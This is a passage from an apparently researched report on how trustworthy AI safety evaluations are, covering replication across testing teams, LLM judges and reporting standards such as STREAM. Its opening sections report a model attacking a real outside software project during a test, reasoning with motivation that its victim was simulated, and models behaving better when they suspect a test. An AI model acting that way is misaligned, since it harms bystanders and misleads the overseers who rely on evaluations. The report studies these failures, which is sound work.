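Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It often cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers keep such a file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found were for the conclusion that the maintainer was fake, which would have made it acceptable to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, but they didn't have enough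 information about its training to check.

To find out how common the behavior was, they built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack someone outside its assigned target. They ran each scenario two to five times per model:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short | Runs in which it stated that its tools' results were fake |
|---|---|---|---|
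| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

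GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when it ran into obstacles and might have gone further in an easier scenario. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

The judge in this study was Opus 5, which also ran the simulations and was one of the models under test. A judge has less room for favoritism when deciding whether a model tried to deliver malicious code than when grading an essay. Classifying a model's reasons for stopping requires more interpretation, so it would be useful to repeat the study with a judge from another company.

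### Two readings of the improvement

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked in 1% of runs or fewer, compared with 60% for Mythos 5. They also said much more often that they might be in a test of alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of its runs. The later models may have learned to respect limits, or to recognize this kind of test and behave well in it. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the drop to better alignment.

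Awareness alone could produce such a drop. Suppose two models attack in 60% of the runs in which they don't suspect a test, and never attack when they suspect one. If the older model never suspects a test and the newer one does in 95% of runs, the older model's overall attack rate is 60% and the newer one's is 3%. The newer model would still be just as dangerous as the older one whenever it didn't suspect a test.

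The models' stated reasons offer some support for the more favorable reading. The newer Anthropic models mainly said that the attack was harmful or out of bounds, while Mythos 5 mainly cited practical obstacles. But a model trying to pass an alignment test would also say that the attack was harmful or out of bounds. The earlier replay of the incident doesn't settle the matter either. After reading transcripts from it, the researchers thought that greater awareness of being tested might partly explain Opus 5.5's perfect record.

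A model that suspects an alignment test may behave better than usual, but one that believes its targets are simulated may attack more freely because it thinks nobody will get hurt. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra said its tools' results were fake, so its 32% attack rate could overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. The attacks were still outside its instructions. In the July incident, Mythos 5 called real people simulated and attacked them, so evaluators can't dismiss an attack just because the model says the target is fake.

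### Making tests harder to recognize

Evaluators can make their tests more realistic. UK AISI built a scaffold that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and it substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test. But realism can also make tests more dangerous. The July test had real victims because it was connected to the real internet. UK AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests, which is safer but gives models more signs that they are in a simulation.

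Another approach is to record every stated suspicion and analyze the runs without one separately. In the example above, 300 runs of the newer model would leave only 15 without suspicion. Even if the model never attacked in those 15, its true attack rate without suspicion could be as high as 18% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). A model may also recognize a test without saying so in writing. Mythos 5 mentioned an alignment test in 2% of its runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the task was for, it identified one 45% of the time. Some of the difference may come from the question, because it prompts the model to think about the task's purpose. The rate of stated suspicion is therefore better treated as a minimum estimate of how often the model recognizes a test.

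Evaluators can use records of ordinary use as a baseline. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often a model showed signs of believing it was in a simulation during real work inside the company. If the same model did so in 30% of test runs, the test would clearly look different from real work. Evaluators can also compare the behavior itself. If a model cuts corners much more often in real use than in tests, the test scores are too favorable. This comparison works best for common behavior. A model doing office work may never get a chance to attack a stranger's software, so a clean record there is weak evidence of what it would do if it had the chance.

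## Do independent teams get the same result?

Even if a team blinds its judge and disguises its test, other teams may be unable to reproduce its score. Medical researchers guard against this by running trials at several hospitals, which also speeds up recruitment. Patients and staff vary more across several hospitals than within one, so a result that holds at all of them is less likely to depend on one skilled surgeon or an unusual local population.

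The sites follow the same written protocol, and each has both a treatment arm and a control arm. Suppose 70% of treated patients and 60% of controls recover at hospital A, while 50% and 40% recover at hospital B. Recovery rates are 20 points lower at B, perhaps because its patients are sicker, but the treatment adds 10 points at both hospitals. If every treated patient had gone to A and every control to B, the trial would have shown a 30-point benefit, with 20 of those points due to the difference between hospitals.

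A simple model separates the parts of any one team's result:

score = true value + site effect + sampling error.

In an AI test, the true value is the average score that one exact version of a model would get on all questions of a certain kind, under the conditions in the protocol. The site effect is the difference in score caused by a team's own prompts, code, settings, computers and graders. Sampling error comes from chance in which questions the test contains and which replies the model gives. Adding questions reduces the sampling error but not the site effect. The margin of error that evaluators publish usually covers only the sampling error.

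When one team tests two models with a setup that treats both alike, the site effect is the same in both scores and cancels out in the difference. Comparisons between published scores often lack this protection. *SmartSearch* (2026), a paper on software that helps chatbots remember past conversations, found that published systems use different LLM judges and give them different instructions. It cites evidence that the wording of a judge's prompt alone can change outcomes by 8–15%. A reader who compares one developer's score with another's therefore can't tell how much of the difference comes from the setups, as in the trial that sent all its treated patients to hospital A.

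The true value can also differ if the teams test different versions of a model. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) could not rule out version differences for 22 models whose names matched on two public leaderboards.

### Three governments test one model

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science) published the results of this first joint exercise (2024). The teams chose easy public benchmarks because they wanted to learn about joint testing, not about the model.

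One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of grade-school math problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The other, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. Its F1 score combines precision and recall, so wrong additions and omissions both lower it.

| Team | Math, first result (%) | Math, after debugging (%) | Reading (F1) |
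|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The first math scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, about six times the errors that the UK and the US reported. Those errors match the standard error for a test with 1,319 questions, the size of GSM8K's test set, so they account for variation in the choice of questions but not for differences between the teams running the test. With a 95% pass mark, the model would have passed the US team's test and failed the UK and Singapore teams' tests.

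A longer test would hardly have helped. With a site effect that typically moves a score by 3.3 points and a sampling error of 0.5, the combined error is

√(3.3² + 0.5²) ≈ 3.34 points.

Four times as many questions would halve the sampling error and reduce the total error to 3.31. Averaging the results of three teams would reduce the total error to about 1.9, if their site effects were independent. Three teams are too few to estimate the size of a typical site effect well, but the difference between 3.31 and 1.9 is large enough that a rough estimate is sufficient.

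The teams then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to output parsing and the token limit. Output parsing is the step in which a program extracts the final answer from the model's text, and a program that expects "1200" might reject "$1,200". The token limit caps the length of a reply, so a model that reaches it before finishing its reasoning gives no answer, even if it would have given the right one. After the fix, Singapore's score was within 0.2 points of the American one.

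The UK's score stayed 1.6 points below the US score, a gap of about 21 questions. Both teams used the same benchmark, so luck in the choice of questions can't easily explain the gap. The US and Singapore had used the same eight worked examples, so a difference in examples may explain some of the remaining gap.

The reading scores, by contrast, differed because the teams prompted the model differently. The US team asked the model to reason first and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the UK and Singapore teams gave basic instructions and didn't ask it to reason. The Singapore team also supplied four worked examples, and the UK team supplied none. No team made a mistake, but one measured roughly what the model does with a plain request and another measured what it does after some elicitation, and their scores were 9.4 points apart. Looking for one true value makes little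 sense until the protocol specifies how much help the model should get. The network responded by reporting the spread of scores across prompting strategies.

A specification curve from any one team could have revealed the reading gap but would probably have missed the parsing problem. A second team with its own code is much better at finding such errors.

Debugging after a comparison can miss shared errors, though, because teams look hardest for errors where their scores disagree and stop looking when the scores match. If all three had misread the same kind of answer, nobody would have had a reason to check. Publishing the first results alongside the corrected ones, as the network did for Singapore, at least lets readers see how much of the agreement came after the corrections. The teams raised preregistration as a way to clarify methods before testing, along with an agreed way to report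 negative results.

### Ten languages, graded in different countries

The network's second exercise, presented in Paris in February 2025, tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the main part. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts and tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards).

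Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan reran the Japanese test and Australia reran the Mandarin one to see whether a different computing setup affected the results. No other language had a second team. An LLM judge scored every answer, and people from the participating institutes then graded the answers in the languages they knew. Where they disagreed with the judge, the human grade counted.

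On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Other languages tended to score slightly below English, though all stayed within about 10–15% of it. Defenses against jailbreaking were weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. But on privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

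This design makes it hard to separate the effect of the language from the effect of the site. If Japanese graders are stricter than French ones, the models will look less safe in Japanese even if they behave identically. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, which is reassuring, but up to a fifth still have other causes.

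The Cantonese test shows how a grader's location can change what a prompt tests. The Canadian team translated the prompts for readers in Hong Kong but graded the answers by the laws and norms that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose Canadian copyright expired in 2016, so it no longer tested whether a model would help someone violate copyright.

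The LLM judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, the model opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. If the judge makes this mistake more often in some languages than in others, it distorts the comparison between languages that the exercise was meant to make.

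The same exercise had a smaller cybersecurity part, in which the UK ran all the tests and other members analyzed the records. This time the members agreed on prompts beforehand and used one software framework. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this sped up the review and avoided work that the November teams had to do afterwards.

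### Agents and a division of labor

The third exercise, later in 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were requests for outright fraud. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file with a hidden malicious instruction. Still others were vague requests that an agent could easily handle unsafely, such as a request to email private data to a contact when two contacts share that name. The tools were simulated, so no real money moved.

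Pass rates by language ranged from about 33% to 57% for one model, with a mean of 46%, and from 14% to 35% for the other, with a mean of 23%. These rates were much lower than in the conversational exercise, but the two exercises used different models and tests, and a "fail" did not always mean harm. Agents also failed if they refused a harmless task or lacked the skill to complete certain tasks. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the benign tasks. The language comparisons are also imprecise, because with 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a 95% interval of about 8 points either way.

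UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* found that two LLM judges grading agents disagreed with human graders on about 23% and 28% of cases on average, more often than the single judge had in the earlier exercise on conversations. In most languages the two judges were too lenient. In one case, a judge noted that the agent had started a harmful task but still classified the result as an outright refusal. Agents are probably harder to judge, but the grading procedure had also changed. After feedback from the earlier exercise, Singapore moved the judges' verdicts off the main grading sheet so that they wouldn't influence the human graders. Some of the closer agreement in the earlier exercise may therefore have come from people seeing the judge's verdict first.

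The human graders also sometimes disagreed with each other. Some gave unclear cases a pass or a fail, while others marked them "not applicable", which excluded them from the calculation of disagreement with the judges.

In a separate part on cybersecurity, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia came closer to a multisite design. They first ran the same baseline, with the same temperature, token limit and number of attempts, to check that their setups were consistent. Each then varied some settings while holding the rest constant. The tasks came from two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode, in which an agent solves a security puzzle to find a hidden string of text.

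Most changes made little difference. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect on success, and doubling the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million barely increased it. One model did no better with a higher limit, even though it had used up its tokens on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. In the 2024 math test, however, a limit that seemed like a technical detail did affect the results. Evaluators can only find out whether a limit affects their results by trying a higher one.

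Temperature was the exception, as higher settings lowered the success of one of the two models. Seah and colleagues call that model Model E, but UK AISI calls it Model F in its summary. The names are pseudonyms, so an outsider can't rerun the test to find out which is right.

These exercises gradually moved away from replication. In 2024 three teams ran the same two tests, but in later exercises members mostly divided the translating, running, grading and analysis among themselves. They covered far more languages and tasks this way, but produced few pairs of scores from which anyone could estimate a site effect. The 2025 exercise on agents appears to be the network's latest joint test. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network's members met again in Seoul in July 2026, when they had just completed the best-practice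 guidance.

### When developers test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models. The two companies used different tests, so the exercise wasn't a replication. OpenAI says it did not aim for exact comparisons, partly because it knows its own models better.

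Because OpenAI ran both companies' models through the same tests, its site effect should have cancelled out in the comparison, but it didn't in one test, StrongREJECT. That test disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways and used an automatic grader to score the replies. The Claude models did slightly worse than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read a large selection of the errors and concluded that the grader had caused most of the gap.

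The grader tended to recognize blunt refusals and misread tactful ones. In one example, a landlord asks how to turn away families, old people and people with disabilities without saying so. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which steered the landlord toward lawful criteria such as credit scores and rental history. The grader made such errors with every model, but more often with Claude. In a clinical trial, the equivalent would be assessors who misdiagnose patients on one drug more often than patients on the other. Even a control arm at the same hospital wouldn't correct this bias. OpenAI's correction is easier to believe because it favored a competitor.

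Another test was probably biased in the other direction. OpenAI's testers had found prompts that could make the company's own models break their instructions, and OpenAI ran the same prompts on Claude. The Claude models did slightly better than o3, but prompts found by testing OpenAI's models might have missed Claude's weak points.

A proper replication would have Anthropic run StrongREJECT on all six models with its own grader. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to testing each other's models again in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The proposed contract covered only released models, and neither company would keep the other's data, according to a Chinese summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies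 dropped the deal after it reached the contract stage.

### New sites without new patients

In a multisite trial, each hospital brings different patients, so agreement between hospitals is evidence that the treatment works more widely. A second AI team usually puts the same questions to the same model as the first. If the two teams agree, the protocol is clear enough for others to follow and the first team probably made no large mistake of its own, but the finding might still not hold for the next model.

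Adding teams doesn't reduce every kind of error, even for a single model. If three teams use the same 1,319 questions and those questions are unusually easy, all three scores will be too high. A wrong answer key or a fault in the test environment would also affect all three. In the 2025 cybersecurity tests, the agents ran into bugs in their virtual machines, such as missing files, on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. UK AISI thinks those tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the bugs may have lowered the scores, and any team using the same environment would probably have run into them.

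A shared framework makes site effects smaller, but it also makes the teams less independent, since they inherit each other's bugs. The value of a second team depends on what it changes:

| What the second team changes | What agreement would support |
|---|---|
| Only the people and computers | Others can follow the protocol |
| Its own prompts and scoring code | The result doesn't depend on the first team's choices |
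| New questions written to the same specification | The result extends to similar questions |
| Another model | The finding may hold for models more generally |

It makes sense to start with the first row, because if a second team changes the prompts, the questions and the model all at once and gets a different result, nobody will know why. But if teams have repeated a test only as the first row describes, it has been checked less thoroughly than someone used to medical trials would assume from the word "replicated".

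### Why outside replications are rare

Outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access, and an independent test would be most useful in the months before release. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key companies have committed to providing access, and asks how to make the results useful. But Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, describes Reuters reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets. If a developer can block a report that contradicts its own score, the public will mostly see replications that succeeded. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that doubts about evaluators' independence are already common.

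Keeping test questions secret causes a similar problem, because a second team can't use them. The first team could share them under contract, but then there is one more place they could leak from. Private logs similarly make it harder to replay a reported incident.

Models also disappear or change. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when it published its 2025 results, so the comparison described models it was replacing. One advantage of the network's reliance on downloadable models is that anyone who kept a copy of Llama-3.1 405B can still repeat the 2024 math test.

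Even when a replication is possible, researchers gain little from doing one. Navaie blames incentives that favor novelty and fast publication over negative results and attempts to disprove claims. The pilot study covered ten alignment papers. A registered follow-up, with at least 30 papers and two coders, should show more precisely how rare independent verification is.

A check can be useful without repeating the whole test. Singapore's first math score was 6.5 points below the American one. On a random sample of 200 questions, a gap that size would be about 13 fewer correct answers, which is enough to prompt someone to check the logs.

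## Do reporting checklists change what developers disclose?

Another team can repeat a test only if it knows how the first team ran it. The three governments found the cause of Singapore's low math score because they shared their code and logs, but most readers of an AI developer's safety results have only the published report. Readers of medical journals are in the same position, and medicine's main response has been the CONSORT reporting checklist, first published in 1996.

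CONSORT covers the report of a finished trial, and its companion SPIRIT, from 2013, covers the protocol written beforehand. One group revised both in 2025, after 317 people rated the proposed changes in an online survey and 30 experts discussed them (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *CONSORT 2025 statement*). The new CONSORT items include access to data and code, authors' conflicts of interest, how the team looked for harms and how it handled missing data. A revised item covers unplanned outcomes, which Goldacre's team often found undeclared.

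*SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items, some of which overlap with CONSORT on registration, blinding and harms. Others concern decisions a team must make early, such as who will monitor the data during the trial and who can stop it. A plan for testing an AI agent with live internet access could usefully name people for both roles.

The main CONSORT checklist focuses on trials with two parallel groups, so researchers have written extensions for other designs. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension for trials of medical AI, keeps the general items and adds others, such as the algorithm's version and an analysis of its errors.

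### What endorsement changed in medicine

Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. One of their main analyses compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not, using 27 measures of completeness: 22 checklist items, four details about blinding and a total score. Reporting was more complete in the endorsing journals on 25 of the 27 measures, and five of the differences were significant at the 1% level. If endorsement were unrelated to reporting, 27 tests at that level would produce about 0.27 false positives on average, so five would be surprising.

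Trial reports in journals that endorsed the checklist were 81% more likely to explain how the next treatment assignment was hidden from the person enrolling patients (99% confidence interval 25% to 161%). If 30% of reports in other journals explained this, about 54% would in endorsing journals. Endorsement made no difference to how well authors described the treatments.

None of the 50 evaluations was a randomized experiment, so the cause is uncertain. Journals that endorse CONSORT may also have stricter editors or attract more careful authors. Three of the review's five authors also led the CONSORT group, and they disclosed this conflict of interest. But the review may understate the effect a checklist could have if journals enforced it. The review counted a journal as an endorser even if it only recommended CONSORT in its instructions to authors, and Turner and colleagues had too little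 information to tell which journals checked that authors followed it.

Studies of other guidelines and methods are less encouraging. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* reports that a review of nine other guidelines was inconclusive about whether endorsement helps. In a randomized trial, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) gave some authors writing templates with the guideline items built in and told others only which guideline to use. They found no reliable evidence that the templates made reports more complete. *Scoping review on interventions to improve adherence to reporting guidelines* (2019) identified 31 ways to get authors to follow guidelines and concluded that the usual journal policies, including requiring a checklist, had not had the desired effect. It cited calls for more active measures, such as having trained editorial staff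 check manuscripts.

CONSORT has probably made trial reports somewhat more complete, but publishing and recommending a checklist does not seem to be enough. This is a problem for AI, where no journal editor can refuse a developer's model report.

### How STREAM works

The closest AI equivalent to CONSORT is STREAM, a standard for model reports that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. The first version covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. For example, evaluators might test whether a model can troubleshoot a virology experiment, because that skill could also help someone make a weapon.

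McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT as a precedent for STREAM, along with preregistration in the social sciences and a reproducibility checklist in machine learning. But they say STREAM draws heavily on an earlier checklist for analyzing reports of weapons-related tests, written by Luca Righetti, one of STREAM's authors. CONSORT therefore seems to have supplied the general idea more than the individual items. The team also took comments from 23 outside experts, including some at AI companies.

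STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. The last column of this table gives the nearest CONSORT items, with their numbers:

| STREAM group | Criteria | What the developer reports | Nearest CONSORT items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger in question, the scores that would rule a capability in or out, and a sample question | Background (6), objectives (7) |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, the source of the answer key, and how people or a model graded the answers | Outcomes (14), sample size (16a), blinding (20) |
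| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and limits | Intervention and comparator (13) |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores, margins of error, number of runs and results under other conditions | Results and precision (26), other analyses (28) |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the test, or why there is no human comparison | Comparator (13), loosely |
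| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what would have changed it, forecasts, time for review and disagreements | Interpretation (29), limitations (30) |

Some of the 28 criteria apply only to certain kinds of evaluation. A developer that used an LLM judge can skip the three about human graders, for example, and one that ran a multiple-choice test without a human comparison has to meet only 19.

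For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum level and one point for meeting the full-credit level. For elicitation, the minimum is a list of the methods used, including how the evaluators prompted the model and whether it had tools. For full credit, the developer must also describe how it designed the prompts and give the resource limits and settings such as temperature. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

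A developer can get full credit under STREAM without following good practice. One criterion requires the developer to name the results that would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether it preregistered this interpretation, either publicly or with a credible third party, but it can answer that it did not. Similarly, a developer that used human graders must state whether they were blinded, but it doesn't have to blind them. STREAM has no such question about LLM judges, although the paper mentions the problem of self-preference.

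### Details that only a third party sees

A sample question from a weapons test could itself be dangerous, so STREAM allows developers to black out parts of it, as long as readers can still see how hard the task is. One of the paper's invented examples is a question about modifying a pathogen. The pathogen's name and the modification are blacked out, but readers can see the four parts that an answer must contain and that the question is about average in difficulty.

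For details that a developer can't safely publish at all, STREAM relies on attestation:

1. The developer leaves the detail out of the public report.
2. It gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute.
3. It says in the report that it has done so.
4. The independent body provides a statement about what it saw, and the developer includes this in the report.

The developer then loses no points for the omission. CONSORT has no such arrangement.

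The value of an attestation depends on what the third party checked. Suppose a developer says it tried 47 ways to get around the model's safeguards. An institute could confirm that it received a list of 47 methods, or that the methods were varied and its own experts found nothing stronger. The second statement would be much more informative, but the institute would need time, expertise and probably access to the model. It would also need to be free to publish an unfavorable statement.

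### Items without a counterpart

STREAM omits several CONSORT items. The ones on random allocation matter little for AI tests, but STREAM also doesn't require a registry number, a link to the protocol or a list of the sites where teams ran the test. It covers conflicts of interest only through the affiliations of the people who wrote the answer key or graded the answers. Readers already know that a developer has an interest in its own results, but they might not know that it paid an outside evaluator.

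CONSORT requires authors to account for every participant at each stage, with reasons for any losses. An equivalent report for an AI test might state that of 1,000 planned runs, 30 crashed, 50 ended in a refusal and 20 gave an unreadable answer, leaving 900 with a score. A reader who sees only the 900 can't tell whether the exclusions changed the result. STREAM requires developers to disclose how far refusals affected the test, but not to account for every run.

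STREAM's most serious omission, at least for tests of agents, is the reporting of harms. CONSORT requires authors to report all harms or unintended events in each group. A report covering only the intended outcome of UK AISI's July 2026 test would have left out Claude Mythos 5's attack on an outside software project. This gap hardly matters for the multiple-choice biology questions that STREAM was designed for, but it would matter if other evaluators extended the standard to cybersecurity. McCaslin and colleagues think that extension would be relatively straightforward.

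STREAM also has requirements that CONSORT lacks. A developer has to predict how much the model might improve over the next three to six months as people find better prompts and tools. If anyone will be able to download the model, the prediction must also cover the next 12 to 24 months, because the developer can't withdraw the model once it is released. The developer must also report how long staff had to consider the results before release and whether any of them disagreed about the risk. These requirements make sense for companies that sometimes finish testing only days before a launch.

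For human uplift studies, whose participants are people, McCaslin and colleagues direct evaluators to SPIRIT and CONSORT themselves.

### Three model reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to grade the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most cases, two of them graded each test separately, and all three then discussed any disagreements. They invited the companies to object before settling the grades. All three had helped write STREAM, so they knew what each criterion meant, but other graders might interpret the wording differently.

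Reed and colleagues listed 23 criteria, apparently counting each set of alternatives as one. Sixteen were each met at least partly by at least one report for at least one test, and eight of these were met fully. No report met the other seven. No report gave a sample question, described its elicitation in full or specified the results that would have falsified its conclusion about the model's capabilities.

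The figure of 16 overstates what any single report disclosed, because it combines the best of all three. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any Opus 4 test, and Google at most 5 of 19 for any Gemini test. These reports were among the most detailed available at the time.

The companies omitted different details, so each could improve by copying the others. All three used versions of the same virology test. Google gave confidence intervals for its scores but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. One of these comparisons is unfair to the experts,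 who had taken a harder version of the virology test. Even so, a reader deciding whether to worry would probably learn more from the human scores than from older models' scores.

Developers have less excuse for omitting falsification conditions. If a developer concludes that its model falls below a danger threshold but doesn't say which results would have put it above, readers can't tell whether any result would have changed that conclusion. Stating the conditions takes a few sentences and doesn't have to reveal any test questions.

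All three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison is a baseline and can't show whether the standard changed what developers disclose. To measure that, graders would have to apply the same criteria to later reports, ideally without knowing which company or year each came from. Even if later reports scored better, the improvement might have other causes, such as new laws or more time for testing.

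### Settings missing from the public record

STREAM relies on developers to fill in a form. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) point out that such forms have often gone unused because they duplicate work. Their system instead gathers published results from leaderboards, testing software and community contributions, and shows readers which details are missing without assigning grades.

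In one example, a reader sees that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The system traces this score to one outside organization's test, which measured accuracy on the advanced problems in MATH-500, a smaller version of the benchmark. Without this detail, readers might assume that the score covered the full benchmark.

The collection contains about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues grouped these into about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The temperature was missing for 93.9% and the limit on answer length for 95.6%. A length limit can affect results, and one helped cause Singapore's low math score.

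The collection had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. For these pairs, outside evaluators had filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic fields, while developers had filled in 0.0%.

These figures cover what the software could collect, which may be less than developers disclosed. A setting that appears only in the text of a long model report could count as missing. The field for a preregistration link was empty throughout the collection, but Reuel and colleagues deliberately leave decisions made before a run to other systems, so the empty field is weak evidence about how many evaluators preregister. The gap between developers and outsiders may also partly reflect which of them use software that saves settings automatically. Still, a setting this hard to find isn't much use to someone trying to rerun a test.

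Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. When several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the 5% threshold ignores sampling error, but readers can't rule out differences in setup if nobody has published the settings.

### Official guidance and the European code

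Governments have begun to publish advice on reporting. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from ISED, the Canadian department that houses the country's AI safety institute, lists five minimum disclosures: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results including statistical uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. To illustrate uncertainty, the guide uses a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right may be no better.

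ISED treats openness as the default but says evaluators should withhold dangerous data, methods for defeating safeguards, and test questions that developers could train on. Under its approach, the public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can get more sensitive details, and the developer may need the full findings to fix its model. Sharing details with a trusted body resembles STREAM's attestation, except that the third party doesn't have to publish a statement. ISED also warns that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming.

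The last section of NIST's draft AI 800-2 covers analyzing and reporting results. The draft is mainly for technical staff who run evaluations, but NIST also wanted comments from people who read the reports, such as procurement specialists. The draft mostly concerns capabilities, and researchers at Princeton urged NIST in their comments to extend it to how reliably models behave.

The best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on this draft but excludes the interpretation of results, for which STREAM has five criteria.

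The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily, goes beyond disclosure. According to the International Network, an appendix to its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it reflects what the evaluator tested rather than a flaw in the setup, such as a faulty scoring program, and external validity if it holds outside the test. A developer could get full credit under STREAM for admitting that it never validated its LLM judge, if it explained why, but under the code the same admission might show that the evaluation fell short. Whether an evaluation meets the code's three requirements depends heavily on who decides, because two of them are matters of judgment.

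This table shows which of the five medical safeguards the three AI reporting standards have borrowed:

| Safeguard | STREAM | Evaluation Cards | ISED's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Developer states whether it fixed thresholds and interpretations in advance | A field for a link | Not included |
| Blinding | Developer states whether human graders were blinded | No warning if missing | Not included |
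| Multisite replication | Not required, though developers describe important outside evidence | Warns when organizations report different scores | Enough detail for others to repeat the test where feasible |
| Reporting guideline | 28 criteria with two levels of credit | Shows which fields are empty | Five minimum disclosures |
| Adverse event reporting | Not included | General risk labels, but no record of events | Not included |

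All three standards have borrowed the idea of a reporting guideline, which is the easiest safeguard to adopt because it doesn't require evaluators to change how they run a test. None has a place to report harm that occurs during testing. Legal duties to report serious incidents are separate from these standards.

### A full report of a weak test

A bad test remains bad however fully the developer describes it. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can satisfy STREAM even if its tests and conclusions are "highly flawed", and say that nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

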